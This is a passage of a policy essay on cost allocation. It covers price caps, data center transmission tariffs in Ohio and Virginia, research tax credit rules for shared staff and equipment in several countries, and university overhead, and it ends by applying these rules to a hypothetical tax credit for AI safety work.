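Under a strict price cap, recording another $1 of cost doesn't raise the price of a regulated service or of a competitive one, because the cap limits the first and the market sets the second. By Rogerson's formula, the company then gains nothing by moving overhead from one to the other, and it loses a full dollar for each dollar it wastes. Braeutigam and the economist John Panzar made this argument formally in 1989, finding that a company under cost-based regulation has reason to misreport how it divides its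 costs and that price caps remove that reason.

The argument is weaker if the regulator resets the ceiling from time to time to match recorded costs. A company that moves $10 million onto the regulated side in the year of a review could collect it every year until the next one. Old errors can also remain in the ceiling. Local telephone companies used general purpose computers for billing and collection services that the FCC did not regulate, but the FCC's rules did not properly charge those services for the computers. Its *Third Report and Order* (1997) changed the rules and required companies under price caps to lower their caps, so that the regulated charges other carriers paid would no longer cover these costs.

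Price caps also weakened the case for detailed cost accounts. In 2008 the FCC released AT&T from its cost allocation rules, mainly because it no longer needed the figures to set the company's rates. That makes sense for a regulator whose price formula ignores costs, but a tax authority that pays a percentage of a company's safety spending still needs the figures to calculate the payment.

### Data centers in Ohio

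Electricity regulators now face a similar dispute over who pays for the power lines, substations and power plants that serve data centers, including those that run AI models. The utility usually recovers its costs whichever customers pay, so the main conflict is between data centers and the utility's other customers. Those customers could pay too much if the utility builds for a data center that then uses less power than promised or closes early.

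In May 2024 the utility AEP Ohio asked for special tariffs for data centers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others filed their own settlement proposal that October, according to the American Public Power Association. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio announced that it had instead adopted a settlement between AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO 2025).

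The tariff applies to new data center loads above 25 megawatts. These customers must pay for up to 85 percent of their contracted capacity, compared with 65 percent before, according to the law firm Vorys. A data center that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay as though it used up to 85. The minimum lasts up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*.

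A minimum charge deals with spare capacity more firmly than the FCC's forecast rule did, because a telephone company could gain by submitting a low forecast. A data center has good reason to be accurate, since it has to pay for any excess capacity it contracts for and may not get the power it needs if it contracts for too little.

It is less clear whether data centers were actually shifting costs to other customers. The commission wrote in its order, quoted by the research institute EPRI, that they bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks". The Ohio Manufacturers' Association called the tariff discriminatory and short on evidence in *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025). A month later, in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), the association said neither the utility nor the commission had offered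 any analysis of cost shifting. Its expert had testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The manufacturers have a point about the evidence, but waiting for proof is risky because a utility can't easily take back a power line after the customer leaves.

### Which hours should count in Virginia?

Dominion Energy is the main utility in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. It used to divide certain transmission charges by each customer's demand in the single hour of the year when total demand was highest. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2020), Dominion argued that under this allocation key, a customer could reduce or even eliminate its charges for a whole year by cutting its demand in that hour.

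Dominion first proposed to use average demand as a backstop. FERC rejected this because the utility had described a hypothetical situation without showing that customers were shifting costs or were likely to. Dominion then proposed a key based on the peak hour of each month, known as 12CP (12 coincident peaks). This time it told FERC that customers had cut demand during the single peak hour to shift charges to others.

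Suppose a factory and a town each use 100 megawatts all year, but the factory shuts down for the year's peak hour. Under the one-hour key, the factory pays nothing and the town pays for everything. Under 12CP, the factory still counts for 100 megawatts in the other 11 months, so it pays 1,100 / 2,300, or 48 percent, of the cost. To avoid the charge completely, it would have to predict all 12 monthly peaks and shut down for each.

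A newer dispute is about whether peaks are the right measure at all. Data centers run almost constantly, while households use much more power on hot afternoons and cold mornings. Consumer advocates prefer a key that combines the summer and winter peaks with average demand. If data centers always use 100 megawatts, and households use 60 on average, 120 in a typical monthly peak and 150 in the seasonal peaks, the data centers' share is:

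- **12CP:** 100 / 220 = 45 percent
- **Seasonal peaks and average demand, with equal weights:** (100 / 250 + 100 / 160) / 2 = 51 percent

In November 2025 Virginia's regulators created a rate class called GS-5 for customers that need at least 25 megawatts and use power fairly steadily. According to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), new GS-5 customers must sign 14-year contracts from 2027. They must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60 percent of their generation capacity. They also provide collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, which good credit can reduce by up to 70 percent.

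The commission had seen a cost study in which the future GS-5 customers earned Dominion a return of only 3.01 percent on transmission, while the other customers in their old rate class earned it 22.41 percent. These returns, which suggest a large subsidy for data centers, depend on the key used to divide costs. The commission noted that the study used "average and excess" and not the 12CP key that sets actual transmission rates. It ordered Dominion to develop alternatives to average and excess, which the Southern Environmental Law Center had criticized for burdening households, as SELC (2025) explains.

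The fight over transmission came in July 2026, when Dominion sought to recover about $1.5 billion. Utility Dive's *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation* (2026) and States Newsroom's *SCC considers making data centers shoulder more of the cost of transmission* (2026) describe what each side wanted:

| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Dominion | Keep 12CP |
| Governor's office | Use seasonal peaks and average demand, and charge large customers directly for upgrades nobody would need "but for" them |
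| State consumer counsel | Consider seasonal peaks and average demand, and charge costs directly where a cause is identifiable |
| Google and Amazon | Let large customers choose to pay for connections up front |
| Microsoft | Don't change the method in a three-month case |
| Commission staff | If the key changes, change it over several years |

Dominion's analyst conceded that the governor's preferred allocation key was "in the zone of reasonableness", and Dominion already uses that key in North Carolina. Several keys were defensible, and each side supported one that suited its interests.

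### What Virginia decided, and what it left open

On July 31, 2026, the commission kept 12CP but adjusted it for the new minimum charges. Utility Dive reports that the largest decrease in an allocation factor was 2.84 percent, for households, and the largest increase was 4.33 percent, for one class of large customers. The expected increase for a typical household was $0.94 a month. Dominion had first estimated $2.90 but lowered its estimate to $0.94 before the hearing, so the drop was not entirely due to the commission's order.

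The commission's larger change was to direct assignment. It ordered Dominion to draft a policy that makes new or expanding large customers pay up front for substations and lines that connect only them to the grid. The payment equals the cost of that equipment minus the revenue Dominion expects from the customer's transmission charges, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. If a connection costs $60 million and Dominion expects $45 million of that revenue, the data center pays $15 million up front. The subtraction prevents Dominion from charging for the same equipment twice, but if the revenue forecast is too high, other customers make up the difference.

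Aton (2026), in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*, expects the decision to shift hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from the public. The governor's office gave a similar figure without publishing a calculation. DiGangi (2026), in *Microsoft 'preserving its ability' to challenge data center transmission costs decision*, reports that the policy still needed further proceedings and that Microsoft kept open the option of an appeal, with a November deadline.

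The cost of a connection that serves one data center is easy to assign, because Dominion wouldn't build it without that customer. It is harder to assign the cost of lines further upstream, which serve many customers. Suppose a region needs a new line once demand grows by more than 300 megawatts, and three data centers of 200 megawatts each arrive. If any one of them hadn't come, demand would still have grown by 400 megawatts, so no single data center is the "but for" cause of the line, but the three together are. This is why Faulhaber's test has to cover groups of services as well as individual ones.

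According to States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026), the commission acknowledged that the new policy might miss upgrades that one or more large customers appear to cause directly. It suggested charging some of these upgrade costs to the whole GS-5 class, perhaps including the cost of Valley Link, a planned 115-mile line toward northern Virginia. Charging the class solves the problem of the three data centers, although its members still have to divide the bill.

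For some large regional lines, the grid operator for Virginia and its neighbors spreads half the cost across the whole region and charges the other half to the beneficiaries it has identified (PJM, 2022). On a $1 billion line, customers across the region therefore pay $500 million regardless of who caused the project. In a complaint to FERC, the state's consumer advocate, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), argued for a much stricter rule, under which data centers would pay 100 percent of the upfront cost of network upgrades, with appropriate credits, and also pay for their continuing use of the grid.

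## How do research tax credits and grants treat people and equipment with two uses?

A tax credit for AI safety would probably resemble the research credits that many countries already offer. Tax authorities have to decide how these credits treat an engineer who spends Fridays with customers, or a machine that runs experiments in the morning and makes products in the afternoon. Agencies that fund university research have a similar problem with professors who also teach.

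Their rules take three forms. A threshold counts the whole cost once research use reaches a certain level, a proportional split counts only the research share, and a fixed percentage counts the same part of the cost whatever the exact share. Some rules combine them:

| Cost with two uses | What counts | Type |
|---|---|---|
| US wages, at least 80% research | All | Threshold |
| US wages, less than 80% research | Research share | Proportional |
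| US rented computers | Research use, unless the company is the primary user | Threshold |
| US software with internal and outside users | 25%, if outside use is at least 10% | Threshold and fixed percentage |
| US and UK fees to unconnected contractors | 65% | Fixed percentage |
| Canadian equipment, at least 90% research | All | Threshold |
| Canadian equipment, mainly research | 50%, in two steps | Threshold and fixed percentage |
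| UK wages, software and cloud computing | Research share | Proportional |
| Australian supporting work that also makes products | All, if research is the dominant purpose | Threshold |
| US grants, for staff and computing centers | Share of work, or hours used | Proportional |

### A researcher at 79 and 81 percent

Under the American research credit, a company normally counts an employee's wages in proportion to the time spent on research. If that proportion reaches 80 percent, the company counts all the wages, under the regulation in the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*. Britain has no such threshold. Under the British government's *Check what Research and Development (R&D) costs you can claim* (2024), a company claims 90 percent of the salary of someone who spends 90 percent of their time on research.

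Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year:

| Time on research | Wages that count, US rule | Wages that count, UK rule |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | $395,000 | $395,000 |
| 81% | $500,000 | $405,000 |
| Difference | $105,000 | $10,000 |

Two percentage points of a 2,000-hour year is 40 hours. The company paid $10,000 for those hours, but under the American rule they add $105,000 to its claim. If the government pays a 20 percent credit on the whole amount, the company receives $21,000 for them instead of the $2,000 it would receive on their actual cost.

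A company can also count more wages by dividing the same work differently. If two researchers on this salary each spend 60 percent of their time on research, $600,000 of their wages counts. If one moves up to 80 percent and the other down to 40 percent, the company gets the same amount of research, but $700,000 counts.

The threshold saves a company from accounting for every meeting and training day. It costs the government little if most researchers do almost nothing but qualifying research. For 100 researchers, it raises the claim from $47.5 million to $50 million if each spends 95 percent of their time on qualifying work, and from $40 million to $50 million if each spends exactly 80 percent. Disputes over timesheets also matter much more near the threshold, because an auditor who moves one researcher from 80 to 79 percent removes $105,000 from the claim.

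The company must also decide which tasks count as research. The work of a scientist's immediate supervisor counts, but that of a manager one level higher does not, even if the manager is a qualified scientist. Typing up laboratory results and cleaning experimental equipment also count, but running the payroll and cleaning the whole laboratory do not. Britain is somewhat more generous to support staff. A company there can claim for the time its personnel department spends recruiting a specific person for a research project, though not for running a payroll it would have run anyway.

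### When two thresholds multiply

The United States applies a separate 80 percent test to the work itself. At least 80 percent of the research activities on a product or process must be part of a "process of experimentation", which means comparing alternatives when the right method or design is uncertain. The company can measure this by cost or by another reasonable, consistent measure. If the project passes, the remaining activities can also qualify, provided they meet the credit's other conditions, according to eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*.

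In one of the regulation's examples, a carmaker wants to lower the hood of a car to save fuel, but a lower hood disturbs the airflow to the engine. Modeling and testing several designs makes up 85 percent of the engineers' work on the update. All of the work can qualify, even though the other 15 percent involves no comparison of alternatives.

A company can't use the wage threshold to pass this test, because an engineer who spends 80 percent of the time on experimentation adds only that 80 percent to the project's total. Once a project passes, though, the two thresholds can compound. Suppose exactly 80 percent of a project is experimentation, the rest qualifies with it, and an engineer spends 80 percent of the year on the project. If the engineer's tasks match the project's mix, only 64 percent of the year (0.8 × 0.8) goes to experimentation, but the whole salary counts.

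If a project fails, the "shrinking-back" rule has the company apply the test again to a smaller part of the product. If a motorcycle engine as a whole fails, the new carburetor inside it may pass. The company can then still claim some credit, and the government gets a narrower claim that is closer to the actual research. But the company has to be able to separate the carburetor's costs from the engine's.

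### Machines in Canada

Until December 1992, Canada gave its research credit only for equipment that companies used almost entirely for research. This worried companies that experimented on the shop floor, where the same machine might also make goods for sale. The government therefore introduced a partial credit for what it calls shared-use equipment, as the Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED Shared-Use-Equipment Policy* (2014) recounts. (SR&ED stands for scientific research and experimental development.)

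Canada's 2012 budget ended credits for equipment bought after 2013, whether shared or not. In December 2024 the Government of Canada announced in *Reforming and Enhancing the Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) Tax Incentive* (2024) that it would restore them under generally the same rules. Parliament did so in March 2026 with the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), which covers equipment acquired since December 16, 2024.

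A company can now count the full cost of new equipment if it intends to use it at least 90 percent for research over the equipment's working life. If the equipment falls short of 90 percent but research is still its main use, the company counts a quarter of the cost after a first period of at least 12 months. It counts another quarter after at least 24 months if research is still the main use. The table compares this with a proportional split for a $300,000 machine whose use stays constant, taking "main" to mean more than half:

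| Research use | Canadian rule | Proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | $0 | $147,000 |
| 51% | $150,000 | $153,000 |
| 89% | $150,000 | $267,000 |
| 90% | $300,000 | $270,000 |

The cost that qualifies for the credit jumps twice here, by $150,000 each time, which adds $22,500 of credit at Canada's basic rate of 15 percent. Between the two jumps, a company earns no extra credit by using the machine for more research.

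The tax agency's example uses a machine at this price, under the earlier version of the partial credit. Research took 81 percent of the machine's running time in the first period and 66 percent over both periods, so the company counted $75,000 each time. In the final year research took only 800 of the machine's 2,000 hours, but the company could still count the second $75,000 because the agency measured use from the day of purchase.

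Full and partial credit require different evidence. For full credit, the company has to show what it intended when it bought the equipment, so its claim depends partly on a forecast. The Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED Capital Expenditures Policy* (2026) lists eight factors that reviewers may consider, including planning documents, the length of the project and how the company has used similar equipment before. Partial credit depends on actual use, so a company can prove a claim for shared equipment fairly directly with a logbook.

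Neither calculation includes idle time. If a machine does research for 90 hours and production for 10, then is idle for the rest of the year, research accounts for 90 percent of its use. Time spent setting it up for an experiment and switching it back usually counts as research.

Canada also denies partial credit for equipment that a company uses for research at first but intends mainly for commercial use. For example, a manufacturer that installs equipment in a new production line gets no partial credit if it always intended to use the equipment mainly for production, even if 70 percent of the use in the first period is for research. A company that does earn a credit may have to pay some of it back if it later sells the equipment or converts it to commercial use.

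The restored credit covers both purchased and leased equipment, but used equipment earns only a deduction. The credit excludes land and nearly all buildings. General office equipment can't qualify for the partial credit, but the tax agency doesn't class computers that way. A company could therefore claim for research servers but not for the building that houses them.

### What is the work mainly for?

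Australia judges some mixed work by its main purpose. Its research tax incentive covers "core" activities, which are experiments, and "supporting" activities, which directly relate to them. If a supporting activity also produces goods or services, it qualifies only if the company does it for the "dominant purpose" of supporting the experiments, according to the Australian government's *Check if you are eligible for the R&D Tax Incentive*. The same condition applies to activities on the list of those that can't be core research, according to its *Assess if your R&D activities are eligible*.

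*Software development activities and the R&D Tax Incentive*, a guide for software companies, defines "dominant" as "most prevailing or most influential". By that definition, a purpose could apparently be dominant without outweighing all the others combined. When a bakery runs a new oven for a week to test a recipe and sells the bread, the trial can qualify in full if the test was the main reason for that week's baking. The trial probably can't qualify in full if the bakery would have baked the bread anyway.

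This tax rule uses the same main-purpose test as the one for computing jobs. Australia has a stricter test for work it is more suspicious of. Research related to tobacco or gambling can be a core activity only if its "sole purpose" is to minimize harm. A casino company could claim for a study of how to help addicts stop gambling, but not if it also wanted to use the study to keep other customers playing.

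That is probably the closest any of these countries comes to a safety credit. It also shows a government choosing the stricter test when a company could profit from describing commercial research as protective. In August 2026 Australia's industry department issued a guide to AI work that explains when training and testing a model may qualify as research (Gliddon, 2026, *Govt issues guide on R&D Tax Incentive eligibility for AI-related work*).

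### Software with two kinds of user

American companies can claim the research tax credit under the ordinary research tests for software that they sell or that lets customers use their systems. Software for their own administration, such as payroll, must usually pass a harder test, which requires a substantial improvement, significant economic risk and no ready-made commercial equivalent.

Some software serves administrators and customers at once. The tax authority presumes that such "dual function" software is for internal use, but offers the company two ways around the harder test:

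1. If one part of the software serves only outsiders, the company separates that part and claims for it under the ordinary tests.
2. If outsiders will account for at least 10 percent of the use of what remains, the company may count 25 percent of its research costs. This is the "safe harbor".

Suppose a company spends $10 million on research for a new ordering system, including $4 million for a part that only customers use. It expects customers to account for 15 percent of the use of the rest. It can count the $4 million plus a quarter of the remaining $6 million, for a total of $5.5 million. If it expected customers to account for only 9 percent, it could count only the $4 million, unless the software passed the harder test.

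The 25 percent stays the same whatever the share of outside use, so it is two and a half times that share at the 10 percent minimum and less than half of it at 60 percent. But the company only has to estimate whether outside use will reach 10 percent, and once it is safely above that, it doesn't matter whether the figure is 35 or 40 percent. It can base the estimate on processing time, the amount of data transferred or the number of screens in the program, as long as the method is objective and reasonable within its industry. It must rely on its intentions when development begins, so it can't wait to see which users would produce the better claim.

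Companies wanted a narrower definition of internal-use software. According to the Federal Register (2016), commenters argued that inventory software is customer-facing because it helps keep the right goods on the shelf, and that marketing software is inherently directed at people outside the company. By that reasoning, almost any program could count as customer-facing. The final rule lists inventory management and marketing as administrative functions, and it doesn't count suppliers who log in to help a company manage its stock as outside users.

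### Why hiring a contractor can enlarge a claim

The American credit counts 65 percent of what a company pays an outside contractor for research, and Britain uses the same percentage for contractors unconnected to the company. With a fixed percentage, no one has to examine the contractor's books, but the rule can reward a company for outsourcing research.

In one of the American regulation's examples, whose amounts could be in thousands or millions, a contractor spends $90 on labor, $20 on supplies, $50 on equipment depreciation and $40 on overhead. It charges its customer $300, which is those costs plus $100, and the customer can count $195 of that toward the credit. If the customer had done the work itself at the same cost, it would have spent $200 and could have counted at most the $110 for labor and supplies, since depreciation and overhead don't qualify.

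The contractor's $100 markup makes this a poor bargain in the example. If the contractor charged only its $200 of costs, the customer would count $130, which is $20 more than for the same work in its own laboratory. A flat percentage therefore counts part of the equipment and overhead costs that the rules for in-house research exclude.

### Renting a computer

The American credit once covered rent on any equipment that a company used for research. In 1986 Congress limited this to computers, which were then so expensive that many small businesses couldn't buy one. A 1989 regulation also required that someone else own and operate the computer, that it be off the company's premises, and that the company not be its primary user. According to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* (2026), the Treasury has not revised these conditions since.

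The credit's rules suited time-sharing, in which many customers used one mainframe through terminals, but they fit cloud computing badly. In the article, contributors from the accounting firm KPMG point out that the rules don't define "primary". If it means more than half of the use, a company would have to find out who else was running jobs on the same servers.

This threshold disadvantages heavy users. Suppose a company spends $1 million on a shared machine, accounting for 40 percent of its use, and another $1 million on a machine reserved for itself. If both machines run only research, and "primary" means more than half, the company can count the first $1 million but not the second. It could claim more by spreading its experiments over many shared machines, even if the reserved one was faster.

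Under the statute, set out in govinfo's *Credit for increasing research activities*, a company also can't count computer rent to the extent that others pay the company for the right to use substantially identical property. This prevents it from claiming a credit on machines that it in effect rents out again.

The American research credit excludes equipment that a company depreciates, so buying a computer doesn't qualify. Ordinary electricity for a research building doesn't qualify either, but a company may claim extraordinary power costs if it can show that the special character of the research caused them. The regulation's examples are laser and nuclear research.

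Since April 2023, companies in Britain have been able to claim tax relief on cloud computing and data licenses that contribute directly to solving a scientific or technological problem. A company that also uses the same service for other purposes makes a "reasonable apportionment" of the cost, according to *Research and Development (R&D) tax reliefs* (2023) from HMRC, the British tax authority. HMRC gives staff hours, the number of licenses and data storage as possible bases for the split. It asks companies to keep evidence, such as a record of who used the service, for how long and why.

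These bases can give very different answers. Suppose a company has a cloud bill of £1 million, and research accounts for 60 percent of staff hours, 40 percent of licenses and 20 percent of stored data. It could count £600,000, £400,000 or £200,000 of the bill as research. American defense contractors must follow a ranking of such measures, but HMRC's guidance offers them only as examples. In its manual on shared software, *CIRD82500*, HMRC also advises officials against detailed inquiries to find a slightly more accurate basis when the company's own is reasonable.

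HMRC is stricter about indirect uses of cloud software, which it excludes. A personnel department's time can count when it recruits someone for a research project, but the cloud software it uses for recruiting can't. HMRC's *CIRD135000* applies the same exclusion under the current schemes. A company that builds its own cloud infrastructure can't claim the set-up costs as cloud computing, though it may be able to claim some of the costs of the staff and software that run it.

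### Computing centers on federal grants

American universities charge direct costs to each federal grant and add a percentage for overhead. A computing center could count as either a direct cost or overhead.

Section 200.468 of the federal grant regulations covers computing centers, wind tunnels, reactors and other specialized facilities. If the costs are significant, a university must bill each project for its actual use, at rates that recover only the facility's total cost. It can't charge federal projects more than its own projects. It must adjust the rates at least every two years to correct for earlier surpluses or shortfalls.

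Suppose a center costs $2 million a year and expects to sell 1 million GPU-hours. It charges $2 an hour, so a project that uses 300,000 hours pays $600,000. If the center sells only 800,000 hours, it falls $400,000 short. If its costs stay the same and it sells 1 million hours the next year, it has to charge $2.40 an hour to make up the difference. Projects therefore pay for idle machines in proportion to the hours they use. This is reasonably fair if everyone benefits from spare capacity, but it is hard on a small project when a large one leaves.

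For staff, Section 200.430 requires a university to keep records that reflect the work its employees actually did and show how their pay divides among their activities. The university can first charge salaries based on budget estimates, but it must correct the charges later if the estimates were wrong. The researcher at 79 percent is charged at 79 percent, and moving to 81 percent adds only two points to the charge. The regulation doesn't require great precision, because teaching, research and administration are often "inextricably intermingled" at a university. For example, a professor who discusses an experiment with a graduate student may be doing all three.

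### Stanford's overhead

Universities recover the costs of libraries, offices and a president's house through overhead, and usage records are little help in dividing those costs. The Navy negotiated overhead with Stanford University on behalf of the whole government. In 1990 Paul Biddle, the Navy's contracting representative there, alleged that Stanford had overcharged the government by as much as $200 million during the 1980s.

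Much of the dispute was about formulas. Stanford and the Navy had signed more than a hundred memoranda that let the university divide certain costs using its own studies instead of the standard methods. Biddle argued that these agreements assigned too large a share of those costs to research. The public heard more about individual charges. At a congressional hearing in March 1991, Representative John Dingell questioned Stanford's president, Donald Kennedy, about flowers, a cedar-lined closet and depreciation on a yacht, which Stanford had included in its overhead accounts.

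The Navy canceled the memoranda that spring and cut Stanford's overhead rate from about 70 percent to 55.5 percent. On $100 million of annual direct costs, that is a loss of about $14.5 million a year. Kennedy announced his resignation in July. But when Stanford and the Navy settled in 1994, the university paid only $1.2 million for more than a decade of disputed costs, and the Navy concluded that it had no claim of fraud or other wrongdoing against Stanford.

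The small settlement suggests that the embarrassing charges were a poor guide to the size of the problem. A charge for a yacht is obviously a mistake, but a library study can move millions of dollars and still be defensible. Stanford had also obtained the government's signature on its methods before using them, much as ATK disclosed its accounting practice before upgrading its rocket motor.

In October 1991 the government limited the administrative part of university overhead to 26 percent of most direct costs. It did not cap the part for buildings and equipment, so a university above the limit had a reason to classify a shared cost as a facilities cost instead of an administrative one.

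### A cap on overhead and a bill by the hour

In February 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced a flat overhead rate of 15 percent. Many universities had negotiated rates above 50 percent. A federal court blocked the change that April, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in January 2026. Courts also struck down similar caps at the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department.

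Such a cap would change how universities charge for shared facilities, because it limits overhead but not direct costs. Suppose a grant has $1 million of direct costs and its researchers also use $200,000 of computing. If the university treats computing as overhead, it receives $1.15 million, and the $150,000 of overhead has to cover the computing and all other overhead costs. If it bills the computing by the hour, direct costs rise to $1.2 million and the university receives $1.38 million.

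In July 2025, university and research associations proposed a different change, the FAIR model, which would replace much of the negotiated overhead rate with specific charges for the facilities and support each project needs. Funders could see more clearly what they were paying for, but universities would need better usage records. Like defense contractors, universities would also have to remove each directly billed cost from the overhead pool.

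## What would each rule do when applied to an AI company?

Like a university that can bill computing by the hour or put it into overhead, an AI company with a tax credit would care a great deal about how the rules let it record shared costs. Take the imaginary company with the $10.4 billion bill, where safety work adds $400 million to total cost, uses 6 percent of the GPU-hours and employs 15 percent of the staff. If the government pays 25 percent of recorded safety costs, the credit could be anywhere from $100 million to $390 million for the same research:

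| How the company records safety costs | Recorded cost | Credit | Credit divided by the $400 million that safety adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | $400 million | $100 million | 25% |
| Direct cost plus base model divided by GPU-hours | $460 million | $115 million | 29% |
| Whole bill divided by GPU-hours | $624 million | $156 million | 39% |
| Shapley value | $900 million | $225 million | 56% |
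| Whole bill divided by headcount | $1,560 million | $390 million | 97.5% |

The last column is the effective subsidy rate. If the company divides its whole bill by headcount, a credit that the law sets at 25 percent pays for nearly all of its safety work.

These rates are averages, and the reward for doing a little more safety work can be very different. Suppose the company has 2,000 employees, of whom 300 work on safety, and each costs $500,000 a year. It now hires one more safety researcher:

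- Under incremental cost, the credit rises by 25 percent of the salary, or $125,000.
- If the company divides the whole bill by GPU-hours, only 6 percent of the salary counts as a safety cost, and the credit rises by $7,500.
- If it divides the whole bill by headcount, safety's share of the staff rises from 300/2,000 to 301/2,001, and the credit rises by about $1.12 million.

The company would profit under the headcount rule from hiring a safety researcher, even if the researcher did no work all year, but the GPU-hours rule would give it almost no new reason to hire safety researchers.

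### Switching keys and choosing a base year

If the company allocates its whole bill by headcount instead of GPU-hours, its credit rises by $234 million, from $156 million to $390 million, even though it does no additional research.

The simplest protection is a fixed allocation key, which should be specified in law. If companies chose their own keys, as defense contractors do, most would start with the most profitable one.

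A credit that covers only increases, like the one ARI proposes, doesn't by itself stop a company from switching methods. If the company records $624 million by GPU-hours in the first year and $1,560 million by headcount in the second, it appears to have raised its safety spending by $936 million. The credit on that increase is again $234 million. If the company has to restate the first year by headcount, both the increase and the credit are zero. The American research credit already requires companies to calculate current and base-period spending consistently.

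With a fixed key and a restated base year, a company can't gain by switching keys, but it can still gain if its bill grows. Suppose it doubles its capabilities GPU-hours at a cost of $10 billion, hires nobody and leaves its safety work unchanged. Under the headcount rule, safety's recorded cost rises from $1.56 billion to $3.06 billion, and the credit on the increase is $375 million. Under the GPU-hours rule, safety's share of the hours falls from 6 to 3.1 percent, so its recorded cost rises by only $7 million and the credit is less than $2 million. Under incremental cost the credit is zero, which is correct because the company did no additional safety work.

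The choice of base year also affects how much a company gains from real research. With the previous year as the base, an extra $100 million of safety spending earns a $25 million credit now but raises next year's base by $100 million. If the company's safety spending is still above its base next year, the higher base reduces that year's credit by $25 million. The company's only gain is a year's use of the $25 million, worth about $2.3 million at 10 percent interest.

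A permanently fixed base year avoids this problem, because new spending never raises the base. But at a company whose costs multiply every year, the base soon becomes too small to matter, so the government pays for safety work that would have happened anyway.

One version of the American research credit sets the base at half of average spending over the previous three years. At a 25 percent rate, the extra $100 million would earn $25 million of credit but reduce the company's credits over the next three years by a total of $12.5 million. This seems a reasonable compromise for AI safety, provided the company restates its spending for all three years whenever a definition changes.

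### A rule for each shared resource

Incremental cost gives the best results in these examples, but a company can't read it directly from its accounts. A tax authority would need a practical rule for each resource:

| Resource | Most workable rule | Record | How a company could still shift costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Count hours used by safety jobs, at one average price per chip type | Job database and lease bills | Label capabilities jobs as safety |
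| Idle and reserved chips | Count hours used, plus the company's average idle rate | Separate logs of reservations and use | Run pointless jobs on reserved chips |
| Base model | Count only extra training done for safety | Plan written before the run | Describe ordinary training as safety training |
| Staff | Count time assigned to safety projects | Monthly assignments, checked against computing jobs | Rename a team or project |
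| Internal AI agents | Charge each task to the project that requested it | Links between agents and jobs | Request capabilities work through a safety project |
| Security and tooling | Leave out ordinary security, and divide shared tools by computing time | Tool logs and security budgets | Move security staff into the safety division |

The price of a GPU-hour matters because companies pay different prices for similar chips. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic buys more expensive short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, and that the company's amended filing puts the cost at $5.0 billion for one quarter.

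Suppose the imaginary company gets three quarters of its GPU-hours at $2 and the rest at $4, for an average of $2.50. Its safety team uses 100 million hours a year, which cost $250 million at the average price. If the company sends all the safety jobs to the $4 chips and claims the actual price, the claimed cost rises to $400 million and the credit rises by $37.5 million. The company's total bill stays the same, because capabilities jobs take over the cheaper chips. An average price for each chip type removes this gain.

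If the safety team didn't use its reserved chips, the company might still have to pay for them. Anthropic owes much of its committed cloud spending regardless of use, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Some commitments are more flexible. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing that describes agreements under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

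Over those 90 days, a safety test on spare chips costs almost nothing extra. Over a longer period, the company could give up capacity it didn't need, so the same test may have a real cost. A rule based on incremental cost must therefore state the period. A year would suit a tax return, but it would mean treating some ten-year commitments as if the company could cancel them.

Companies should not be able to claim every chip they reserve for safety. If the safety team reserves 10,000 chips all year at $2.50 an hour and uses them half the time, the full reservation costs $219 million and the hours used cost $109.5 million. If the company's chips are idle 7 percent of the time on average, as in Dean and Larsen's example, a fair allowance for idle time raises the claim to about $118 million (109.5 / 0.93). The company bears the cost of any further idle time, so it has a reason to lend the spare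 chips to another team.

### People, agents and tools

Staff can change projects faster than an annual plan allows for. In May 2026 Anthropic moved resources from a project called "Moonshot R&D" to another goal in its safety plans, and pushed back the target date for the project's first phase from mid-May to the end of September.

That move stayed within Anthropic's safety plans, but a move to capabilities work would change a tax claim. If 50 safety researchers switched to capabilities work in July and the company claimed their salaries for the whole year, it would overstate its safety costs by $12.5 million. Monthly project records would prevent most such errors, and an auditor could compare the records with the job database. Someone who records a month of safety research but launches only product training jobs should have to explain why.

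Salaries are at least fairly easy to subsidize separately. The post *Tax incentives for AI safety* suggests letting a company deduct an extra 50 percent of a safety researcher's salary from its taxable income. At the 21 percent US corporate tax rate, this would save the company $52,500 on a $500,000 salary, compared with $125,000 from a 25 percent tax credit. According to the post, the idea isn't promising in its current form.

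AI agents don't fill in timesheets, but they leave detailed computing records. They also make headcount an increasingly poor allocation key. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. When Claude leads a task, it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises.

Suppose agents replace 100 of the imaginary company's 300 safety researchers and the total bill stays the same. Safety researchers fall from 15 to 10.5 percent of the staff, and the company loses $116 million of credit under the headcount rule. If agents instead replace 100 capabilities employees, the credit rises by about $21 million, even though the amount of safety work is the same in both cases.

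Charging an agent's computing to the project that requested it is better, but one agent may serve several projects. If it spends 300 GPU-hours on a safety request and 700 on a product, the company should charge 30% of the agent's setup costs to safety and 70% to the product. A job that can't be traced to a request should count as capabilities by default, so that the company has a reason to record which request each job came from.

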